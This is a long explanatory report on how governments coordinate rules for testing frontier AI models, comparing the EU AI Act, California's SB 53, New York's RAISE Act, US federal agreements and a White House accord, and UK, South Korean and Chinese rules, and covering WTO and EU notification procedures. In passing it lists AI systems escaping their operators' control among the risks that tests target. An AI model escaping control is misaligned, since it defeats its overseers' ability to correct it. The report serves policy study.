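# International coordination of the rules for testing frontier AI models

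## What is being coordinated, and why do governments want it?

International coordination of frontier AI testing refers to governments' efforts to make their rules for testing the most capable AI models fit together. Several governments now require such tests or ask developers to submit to them, but they differ on which models need testing, who tests them and what follows from the result. Coordination ranges from a call between two officials to a joint agency that decides for several states. Most of its tools come from older fields, such as trade in goods and chemical safety, where regulators have long had to deal with products that cross the borders where their legal powers end.

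### Models, tests and testers

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, but the boundary is hard to draw. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models by capability alone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) also uses size, measured in training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Several laws use compute as a threshold because officials can check it before anyone knows what the model can do. By Belfield's figures, training OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many.

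The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report led from Beijing and Cambridge, covers frontier models and the agents and robots that companies build on them, but sets no threshold for what counts as frontier. So a government that selects models by the number of operations used to train them and one that selects them by capability could agree on every principle and still test different models.

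A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous capabilities, behaves in unwanted ways or has safeguards that work. A tester may examine these separately, for example by switching off a model's refusals to see whether it can break into a practice network, then switching them on again to see whether the attack still succeeds. The World Internet Conference wants evaluators to distinguish the harmful capability from the risk that remains after safeguards. Pre-deployment testing is safety evaluation before the model's public release. A national evaluator is a government body that does this work, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It need not be a regulator, and it may find a dangerous capability but have no power to stop the release.

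### The rule, the method and the use of the result

In a hypothetical case, a company trains a model in its home country and runs it on rented servers in a host country. Criminals use the model to break into a hospital's network in a third country. The home country's courts have jurisdiction over the engineers and the test records. The host country can order the data centre to cut off the service. The hospital's country suffers the damage and perhaps has the best evidence of how the attack worked, but it may have no jurisdiction over the company.

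These governments could have aligned their legal rules on who must test and when in advance. If the home country requires a test before release and the host country requires one only above some level of compute, the company may have to test its model under the home country's rules but not the host country's.

They could also have aligned their test methods. The World Internet Conference notes that two evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model if they classify risks differently, use different benchmarks or set different tasks for the red team (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses). Perhaps the home country tested the model as a chatbot, while the criminals gave it network tools.

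Governments may also use test results differently, so an identical score can lead to different decisions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review that ends by recommending a treaty, describes such a disagreement. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is very different from helping a novice build a weapon. He therefore wants tests striking enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence that a model is safe. A government that agrees with Righetti might allow our model to be released on a score that one that agrees with Miotti and Wasil would find insufficient.

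Agreement on one of these does not guarantee agreement on the others. Evaluators can use the same method for years without any legislature changing a law, and two countries with near-identical laws can still refuse to accept each other's test reports.

### From exchanging information to a joint body

In *Why does international regulatory co-operation matter and what is it?*, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) describes a continuum of ways for governments to work together on rules. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) has built a similar scale from the country's long experience with Australia. In general, tighter arrangements can deliver more consistency but leave a government less room to act alone.

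In the loosest form of coordination, officials exchange information. For example, the home country's evaluator might tell its counterpart in the hospital's country that a new model is unusually good at finding software flaws. MBIE's *Informal cooperation* lists early warnings among the benefits, along with trust that makes a later formal deal more likely. Governments give up almost no freedom. APEC, the forum of Asia-Pacific economies, points out that either side can change its policy without consulting the other, and that leaving is easy. This also means the arrangement depends on goodwill and on people keeping up the relationship.

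Consulting requires somewhat more of governments. A government planning a testing rule shows other governments the draft and hears their comments. It still makes the final decision, but somewhat more slowly, and if it has promised to answer the comments, it must also give reasons.

Common standards come next, and how much control governments give up by adopting them varies a good deal. In trade law, a standard is a document from a recognised body, and following it is voluntary. Three evaluators could adopt the same standard for testing hacking ability and each still set its own pass mark. Writing the same text into law goes further, and MBIE's *Harmonisation* calls this the most comprehensive formal type of cooperation. The OECD warns that, at the extreme, national administrations stop developing rules and merely transpose international ones. Practice can still diverge under a shared text.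 EU member states, for example, turn directives into their own law and enforce them with their own inspectors.

Under equivalence, the rules stay different, but one government decides that another's rule achieves the same result and accepts compliance with it. It can do this alone. In April 2020, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration let healthcare staff use disposable respirators that met other countries' requirements, even if the US approval body had not approved them. If the hospital's country treated the home country's testing regime this way, it would give up direct control of the test, and any weakening of the foreign rule would weaken its own protection until someone noticed.

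Mutual recognition makes the acceptance reciprocal. Governments seldom recognise each other's rules outright. The OECD lists the European Union, the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand, and a few narrow cases. More often, governments accept each other's test results and certificates. MBIE's *Mutual recognition* also includes a milder form, in which a regulator uses a foreign regulator's work but makes the final decision under its own law, as patent offices do when they rely on each other's searches. Partners in mutual recognition have to coordinate planned changes, and each may gradually lose room to set its own policy.

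The closest form of coordination is delegation to a joint body, which tests or approves on behalf of all its members. MBIE's *Joint institutions* describes this as attractive where expertise is scarce and small countries can pool their resources. Such bodies are rare. They need special binding agreements and answer to more than one government, each with its own way of holding an agency to account. Members also can't simply substitute their own decision when they dislike the joint body's.

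This order is for convenience. Governments can mix the steps, and MBIE expects them to in *The cooperation spectrum offers a range of options*. Standards in particular appear at two points in the order. A voluntary standard usually helps make mutual recognition possible, while APEC treats mutual recognition as a building block towards identical law. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, observes that the tightest forms of cooperation remove the most friction for companies but become harder to achieve with each country that joins.

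### Why governments coordinate

The most familiar reason for coordination is to avoid duplicated work. According to the OECD, companies facing divergent rules must pay to find out what each country requires, adapt their products, and prove compliance to each administration separately. For a model developer, proving compliance separately would mean running much the same dangerous-capability tests several times, with small variations. Chemicals are a rare case where the savings from coordination have been estimated. The OECD credits its Mutual Acceptance of Data system, under which governments accept each other's chemical test data, with helping to save more than EUR 309 million a year. APEC attributes the same sum to the OECD's wider environment, health and safety programme, so the share that comes from accepting test data is unclear. It is also unclear how far the figure applies to frontier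 AI. Belfield expects frontier governance to concern only five to ten of the world's largest companies, which suggests that duplicated work would cost less in total than in chemicals, although a delayed release might hurt a developer more than the cost of the test.

Governments also worry that developers will choose the jurisdiction with the laxest rules, or that states will loosen their rules to attract developers. Scholefield and colleagues argue that competitive pressure between states could lead to safety being neglected. This argument is based on incentives and probably applies unevenly. Frontier training needs huge, visible and expensive data centres that can't be moved quickly. It looks much easier to serve a finished model from another country, or to withhold it from a country with demanding rules.

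The hospital case points to what is, to my reading of the incentives aside, the plainest reason: harm crosses borders.

A country can be attacked with a model it had no part in testing. Scholefield and colleagues add that the hardware supply chain is global, so even checking whether a country keeps its promises will probably require help from other countries. Governments that agree on little else seem to share the concern. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds the same four fears across rival powers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape their operators' control. These shared fears make an agreement conceivable, but governments would still have to settle who should test for what.

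Finally, few people can do this work. In September 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues listed six outside organisations that evaluated frontier models for large-scale risks, though they did not claim the list was complete. Governments have since built up their own evaluators, but unevenly. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 2026 and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. A country without a capable evaluator has to rely on one from elsewhere or trust the developer.

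### Why they might hold back

Coordination can come too early. Small changes to a prompt's wording can significantly alter a model's test results, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a 2024 statement by the UK AISI that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. Agreed compute thresholds can also become outdated quickly, and a single government can correct them faster than a group of thirty can. The treaty proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the lowest of these would have covered GPT-2. By July 2026 the GCSP article was suggesting a threshold between 10²⁶ and 10²⁷. Heim and Koessler, whom the review cites, think thresholds may need revision as often as every couple of months. One of the proposed treaties would have its members meet at least once a year to revise them.

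A common test also gives every evaluator the same blind spots. Suppose that three evaluators use unrelated tests, each with a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular flaw. The chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or just under 3 per cent. If all three run the same test in the same way, the chance is roughly 30 per cent. Real evaluators read the same research, so their errors are never fully independent. But the worry has some basis, since in 2023 Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that outside evaluators working with the leading developers appeared to look only at extreme risks and to neglect other harms to society. Sharing results while keeping some tests different would avoid part of this problem, though evaluators would duplicate some work.

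Countries can also learn from differences in their rules. If one requires tests before release and another relies on incident reports afterwards, both can see which works better. Harmonising the rules removes that chance to compare, and the OECD accepts that harmonisation may stifle innovation in regulation.

Coordination may also weaken the rules, because a text that every government must accept may contain only what the most reluctant one will tolerate. MBIE warns that mutual recognition without strong trust raises fears of a race to the bottom. The OECD's evidence suggests that cooperation comes more easily between economies of unequal size, where one makes the rules and the other takes them. A small country may then end up instead with a strict rule that suits another country.

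How these considerations balance depends on what governments are trying to align. The OECD considers cooperation necessary in areas with certain features, including settled science with shared methods and problems that no government can solve alone. Frontier models clearly pose problems that no government can solve alone, but the science and methods for testing them are not yet well settled or widely shared. This favours exchanging information and running joint tests now, while being cautious about binding anyone to the results. The World Internet Conference similarly proposes exchanging methods and conducting joint evaluations before gradually exploring mutual recognition.

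### Three kinds of legitimacy

When a government gives up freedom to act, its voters lose some influence too, and the OECD concedes that people can come to see international rulemaking as inaccessible and not accountable enough. Political scientists distinguish three grounds for accepting a rule. Input legitimacy means that those affected had a say, for example because the parliament of the hospital's country debated and voted on whether to rely on the home country's tests. Process legitimacy means that the rule's makers worked openly and accountably, for example by publishing a draft test standard, the comments on it and their replies. Output legitimacy means that the rule works. In the hospital example, the test exposes the weakness before release, the company repairs it, and the attack fails. A small group of skilled evaluators might well achieve output legitimacy even if nobody outside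 the group knows how they chose the test.

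## What do national rules on testing require, and where do they conflict?

Most of the compulsory rules require developers to test their own models, while US and UK government testers examine models only when developers invite them. The rules differ more in which developers they cover, how much the public sees, and what happens to a company that ignores them.

### The European Union

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains the most detailed duties. Article 51 defines a category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly those whose capabilities match the most advanced models, and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to it. On Belfield's figures, GPT-4 would have crossed that threshold in 2023. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that the European Commission can amend the criteria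 as the technology develops, and that a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if it exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" and to document adversarial testing by a red team (activeMind.legal, *Article 55*). Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft. The definition of systemic risk is broad, covering public health, security, fundamental rights and society as a whole (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*), and few standardised protocols exist for testing any of these risks.

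The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of the gap. Its safety and security chapter narrows the compulsory analysis to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against those criteria, and before release writes a report for the AI Office, the Commission's department for these models. It must normally also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator can be found. Signing is voluntary; Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign must still comply with Article 55 and show how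 they do so.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It would normally start by using Article 91 to request the documentation that the developer has to keep and any further information the Commission needs to check compliance. In the request, it must state the purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and list the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer before the Commission sends the request.

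If the documents don't settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so to check compliance or investigate systemic risks, and the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A 2026 implementing regulation, published on EUR-Lex, is based on the articles that let the Commission set detailed procedures for these evaluations and for fines. Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

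So in Europe, developers test their own models, and a public body can test them too if needed. There is no licensing system, so developers don't have to wait for the AI Office to approve a model before releasing it.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on public disclosure. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. A covered developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

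Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they look for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, how they reduce the danger, and how they use outside assessors. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent of any outside testing. They also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. Smaller frontier developers publish a much less detailed report describing the model and its intended uses.

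California's statute requires a large developer to follow its own published framework but prescribes no particular test. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that commits to little therefore has little to violate, although the public can read what it committed to. The statute's "catastrophic risk" is also narrower than the EU's "systemic risk". It means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, or a model's escape from control. A developer could leave mass manipulation out of its Californian framework but would have to analyse it under the EU Code.

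New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have gone further than California's law by forbidding any release that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and copied much of California's law, including its compute and revenue thresholds. New York thus aligned its rules with California's without any agreement between the two states. It kept higher penalties for repeat offenders, up to $3 million after a first violation, and created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

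Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, and more states may follow. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill on published safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems.

### Agreements and an accord in Washington

The US federal government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that CAISI entered further agreements in 2026 for unclassified evaluations of cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Developers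 can legally refuse testing, and CAISI has no power to block a model that performs badly.

In May 2026, the US administration considered requiring developers to obtain government clearance before releasing some frontier models, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about how quickly attackers could exploit software flaws. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's reviews, according to the National Law Review. An executive order followed in June, but federal policy still relied on self-regulation, and its details remained unclear to outsiders. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others in early August to end the confusion over how it meant to regulate frontier models. Smaller developers were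 unhappy with the secrecy, which also prevents foreign regulators from aligning their rules with US policy.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the next federal text, a public page of commitments that circulates under two names. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* gives the signed document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) includes a White House post that calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The two reports almost certainly describe one document, because they quote the same four commitments in the same words and list the same six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia).

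Each company promises to have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team that checks whether those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then also assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent directors receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

Under the text quoted by Free Press Journal, the auditor assesses whether "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". An auditor could do that by inspecting the company's procedures and records, without trying to make the model help with a weapon. The four commitments also set no compute threshold or pass mark, and the findings go to the company's board rather than to CAISI or the public.

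Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reads the accord as confirmation that the US will stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, likewise calls it voluntary and sees a path towards a self-regulatory standard, with questions still open. The accord has one indirect means of legal enforcement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can act against companies that deceive the public. A signatory that falsely claimed to have had its audit might face a case, but one that quietly abandoned the commitment would be much harder to punish.

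The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. Congress already had a bill that would make some of them law.

### Federal pre-emption after the November elections

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It uses California's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). These duties would vary with the developer's size. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell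 & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The bill would also have pre-empted, or replaced, state rules. Section 9(b) of the July text bars states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would all be pre-empted. A foreign government would then have had one American rule to compare instead of several.

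The elections of 3 November made that outcome less likely. Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Trahan has since been reworking the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that her version would override only state laws less stringent than its own rules, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on. In her outline of 19 November, Trahan calls the approach "floor preemption", but she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

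A federal floor, which lets states set more protective rules, can be hard to apply. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". Suppose one state requires a public report of every test and the federal law requires a confidential audit by outsiders. Neither is clearly more protective, because more people can see the report but the audit may be more thorough.

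By early December, Congress had not passed a law pre-empting state laws on frontier AI. The bill lapses when the current Congress ends at the start of January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto a version he disliked. Crowell & Moring expects divided government to leave the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

The administration has meanwhile tried to achieve pre-emption without Congress. Broadband Breakfast lists the main attempts:

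- Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones.
- A White House framework of March 2026 called for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In July the FTC sought comments on a proposed statement that a state law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

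None of these is a statute, and none repeals SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Pressure can still lead states to change their own laws. Colorado rewrote its AI Act after xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which opposes federal pre-emption by executive action, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

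### Britain, South Korea and China

The UK's national evaluator, AISI, is capable but has no statutory backing. It tests models before and after release under voluntary arrangements with developers and publishes some of its findings. When AISI has reported that a safeguard fails, companies have often fixed it. But a developer may refuse or limit access, or release a model despite AISI's findings.

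South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is closer to the European model but has a much smaller penalty. It covers systems that exceed a compute threshold, which the government set by decree at 10²⁶ operations, and that meet further criteria on how advanced they are and how much harm they could do. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's life, set up a process for monitoring and handling safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. The law doesn't prescribe tests of particular abilities, such as hacking. If a developer falls short, the ministry can order it to comply, and ignoring the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). The government has announced a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. For a large developer, the order and the publicity would probably matter more than the fine.

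China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, instead regulate services offered to the public in the mainland, whatever the size of the model behind them. A service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch, which makes China's system the closest of these to licensing.

The accompanying technical standard specifies the test in unusual detail. The developer, or a firm it hires, builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 types of risk and draws samples from it. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a separate set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones. Most of the 31 risks concern content, such as political speech, discrimination, commercial violations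 and privacy, so a model could pass by a wide margin and still be able to break into a hospital's network. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance, with no compulsory test.

### The rules side by side

Leaving Illinois aside, the main rules and voluntary arrangements compare as follows.

| Rule or arrangement | Coverage threshold | Is testing compulsory? | Who tests | What is published | Maximum penalty |
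|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Commission can designate others | Yes | Developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; AI Office if needed | Summaries under the Code, where needed to reduce risk | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶; main duties also need revenue above $500 million | Indirectly, through the developer's own framework | Developer; outsiders optional | Framework and summary of risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
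| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | Indirectly, as in California | Developer; outsiders optional | Much as in California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| CAISI agreements | None in law | No | CAISI | At CAISI's discretion | None |
| White House accord | "Frontier models", undefined | No; signatories promise monitoring and audits | Developer and an external auditor or evaluator | No stated duty | None of its own |
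| UK testing | None in law | No | AISI | At AISI's discretion, within its arrangements with developers | None |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10²⁶, plus other criteria | Risk assessment is; no set test | Developer | No general duty; results go to the ministry | 30 million won |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services able to influence opinion; no compute threshold | Yes, before launch | Developer or hired firm; authorities check | List of registered services | Suspension, and fines under other laws |

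Who is covered also depends on how compute is counted, and governments don't all count it the same way. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate synthetic training data. California's definition counts the original training run and later fine-tuning or other material changes, but doesn't mention synthetic data. The same model could therefore have different compute totals under the two rules, which matters when it is just below a threshold.

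### Two invented developers

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, sell in Europe, the United States and South Korea but not in China. Alder is an established software firm with $3 billion in annual revenue and a model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Birch is an investor-funded start-up with $80 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, five times as many as Alder's.

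Alder's model is above the EU threshold, so Alder must evaluate it under Article 55 unless it persuades the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk. The maximum fine would be 3 per cent of Alder's $3 billion revenue, or $90 million. Because the model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Alder is not a frontier developer in California or New York, whatever its revenue. South Korea's frontier duties do not apply to Alder for the same reason, and neither would the FRONTIER Act. If Alder trained its model very efficiently, or on the outputs of a stronger one, the model may be as dangerous as Birch's, but only the EU would legally require Alder to evaluate it.

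Birch is above every compute threshold, and the EU requires it to do the same testing as Alder. Because three per cent of its revenue is only $2.4 million, its maximum EU fine is €15 million, roughly a fifth of its annual revenue. South Korea's law probably covers it too, depending on the other criteria. In California, however, it is only a small frontier developer. It must publish the thin report and disclose serious incidents, but it needs no safety framework or public summary of catastrophic-risk tests, and SB 53's civil penalty is directed at large developers. New York's duties for large developers don't apply to it either.

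If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys Birch, California counts the two companies' revenue together. Birch then becomes a large frontier developer and owes the full set of duties, although its model has not changed. The rule makes some sense, since a rich parent company can pay for testing. But it also means that American states regulate the most capable model in this example only lightly until a wealthy company buys its developer.

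If either company opened a public chatbot in China, it would also have to pass the content test there, whatever its compute or revenue.

The EU's compute threshold is lower than California's, and it will cover more and more developers as computing gets cheaper, including some well behind the frontier. The Commission can raise it by delegated act, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the state's definitions, which the legislature has to pass. So the gap between the two thresholds may close or widen for reasons that have little to do with safety.

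### Duties that differ and duties that collide

Birch could comply with all of these rules, though it would take its lawyers a lot of work. Two rules conflict only when one requires something the other forbids. If California requires a published framework and the EU requires a report to the AI Office, Birch can write both and reuse much of the text. Where two rules set different deadlines for reporting an incident, it can meet the shorter one. If one country bans a model and another permits it, Birch can still comply with both, because no law requires a company to release a model.

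The testing rules of the EU, California, New York, South Korea and China don't clearly impose any two duties that a developer can't meet together. This conclusion is based on the texts of the rules, which courts have barely begun to interpret. The first conflict seems most likely to arise in one of three places.

A detailed report of how a model failed may help attackers. SB 53 and the EU Code avoid a conflict between publication and secrecy by letting companies withhold some details. SB 53 allows developers to remove trade secrets and material that would endanger public safety or national security, as long as they describe what kind of material they removed and why. The EU Code allows companies to publish summaries that leave out sensitive details.

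Chinese content rules could require a refusal that European customers would find objectionable. The developer can run a separate version for China, although this is expensive and testing one version provides little information about the other.

The most serious potential conflict is over foreign officials' access to models and data. Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission request a model's source code. China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of Chinese authorities. If the EU's AI Office counts as such a body and demanded files held in China, a Chinese developer selling in Europe might have to break one law or the other. Approval from the Chinese authorities would remove the conflict, but they haven't yet had to make that decision in public. The United States could create a similar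 problem by restricting the export of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Online safety law, a neighbouring field, offers an example of rules that come closer to conflicting. At the December panel that Keith reports, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He argued that inconsistent rules burden small firms most and may drive some services out of a state.

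In the United States, courts can resolve conflicts between state and federal law, because valid federal law prevails when a company can't obey both. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the same panel that this ordinary rule, combined with a strong federal law, would be enough. No court has similar authority over both the EU and China. If China blocks a Commission request for code, the two governments will have to settle the dispute themselves, or the developer will have to leave one of the markets.

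## How do governments warn and consult each other before making a rule?

A government can warn others of a planned rule by sending a draft-rule notice while it can still change the rule. A consultation duty requires the government drafting the rule to hear other governments' comments, and sometimes to answer them. Both practices come from trade in goods, where a new safety rule in one country can shut out another country's exports. The EU, for example, notified its draft AI Act to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in November 2021. In March 2022 China objected to the EU's plan to let officials see the source code of some AI systems. The EU adopted the Act two years later.

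### The WTO procedure

The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* contains the main worldwide rules. It applies to technical regulations, which are compulsory requirements for products, and to the tests and inspections that check compliance with them.

A member of the World Trade Organization must give notice of a draft technical regulation if the draft may significantly affect other members' trade and either departs from the relevant international standard or has none to follow. Few settled standards exist for testing frontier models, and a handful of companies sell those models in much of the world. Most compulsory testing rules would therefore probably meet both conditions, provided they count as technical regulations.

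Under Article 2.9, the government first publishes a notice that foreign companies can find. It then tells other members, through the WTO's secretariat, which products the rule will cover and why it is needed, while the draft can still be changed. If another member asks, the government supplies the draft and, where possible, identifies the parts that depart from international standards. It must allow "reasonable time" for written comments, discuss them on request and take them into account, but it doesn't have to accept them or publish a reply. Article 5.6 sets out the same steps for a new testing procedure.

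The WTO's committee on the agreement recommends allowing 60 days for comments, and governments often do so. For example, SLSI's *TBT Notification* (2025), a list from Sri Lanka's standards body, pairs East African food notices of 15 May 2025 with the date 14 July, 60 days later. After adopting a rule, a government should give companies a reasonable interval to adapt. WTO ministers agreed in 2001 that this would normally be at least six months, but it can be much shorter in practice. The WTO's *Energy Conservation Program* (2025), a US notice about testing heat pumps, gives 9 September 2025 as the date of both publication and entry into force.

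In an emergency, a government can skip the early steps. Article 2.10 covers urgent problems of safety, health, environmental protection or national security that "arise or threaten to arise", so a government needn't wait for an attack. A test showing that a model could break into hospital networks might well be enough. The government must notify other governments as soon as it adopts the rule, explain the urgency and still accept comments.

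If written comments don't settle the matter, another government can raise a "specific trade concern" in the committee, which meets about three times a year. The government responsible for the rule answers, and others may speak in support of the complaint. The committee can't overturn or suspend the rule. At the June 2023 meeting, members raised 10 new concerns and 58 old ones, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*.

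A formal dispute is the last resort. In *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements*, Lachmann (2025) counts 57 disputes involving the agreement, 11 of which led to findings under it. The WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning at the end of the 2010s, so a government that loses a dispute can now block the outcome by appealing to a body that can't hear the case.

### The EU's standstill

EU member states must listen to comments on a draft rule and wait before adopting it. *Directive (EU) 2015/1535* (2015) requires a member state to send the Commission any draft technical regulation, with the reasons for it, while substantial changes are still possible. The Commission passes the draft to the other member states. The state that sent it may not adopt it for three months, a pause known as the standstill.

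The Commission and the other states can respond with ordinary comments, which the state proposing the rule must take into account as far as possible, or with a "detailed opinion", which warns that the rule may obstruct trade within the EU. Of the two, only a detailed opinion extends the pause, and the state must report how it will respond to it. The Commission can obtain a longer pause if the EU is preparing its own law. The total waiting times depend on whether the rule concerns a product or an online service, and NSAI's *EU directive 2015/1535* also sets them out for Irish officials.

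| Response to the draft | Product rule | Online service rule |
|---|---|---|
| None, or ordinary comments | 3 months | 3 months |
| Detailed opinion | 6 months | 4 months |
| Commission announces a future EU law | 12 months | No extension |
| EU proposal already covers the matter | 12 months | 12 months |
| Council then adopts its first-reading position | 18 months | 18 months |

If the state significantly widens the rule or makes it stricter during the pause, it has to notify the draft again. It can skip the pause for urgent reasons such as a serious and unforeseeable threat to public health or safety, but it must explain the urgency to the Commission.

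The Court of Justice made this procedure enforceable in national courts in 1996, when it held in *CIA Security* that those courts must refuse to apply a rule that a government should have notified to the Commission but did not. A Belgian company had sued two competitors for claiming that its burglar alarm didn't meet Belgian legal requirements. The competitors asked the Belgian court to stop the company from trading, partly because the alarm lacked official approval, but Belgium had never notified the rule requiring that approval. In *Unilever*, four years later, the Court of Justice took the same view of a labelling rule that Italy had notified but adopted during the standstill.

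In the EU, an un-notified rule stays on the statute book, but a company can defend itself by pointing to the missing notice. A developer fined for skipping a compulsory model test could try this defence, but it has limits. In 1998 the European Court of Justice ruled that a Dutch driver couldn't use it to escape a drink-driving charge, even though the Netherlands hadn't notified its breathalyser rules. At the WTO, only governments can bring a case, so the developer would have to persuade its own government to act.

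### Earlier warning under TTIP

The EU sought earlier warning of American rules, but not a standstill, in the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP). The two sides negotiated this trade deal from 2013 and dropped it after the 2016 US election. In February 2015, the EU proposed that each side publish, at least once a year, a list of its planned regulatory acts, with their scope and objectives. A planned testing rule could have appeared on the list before anyone had drafted it.

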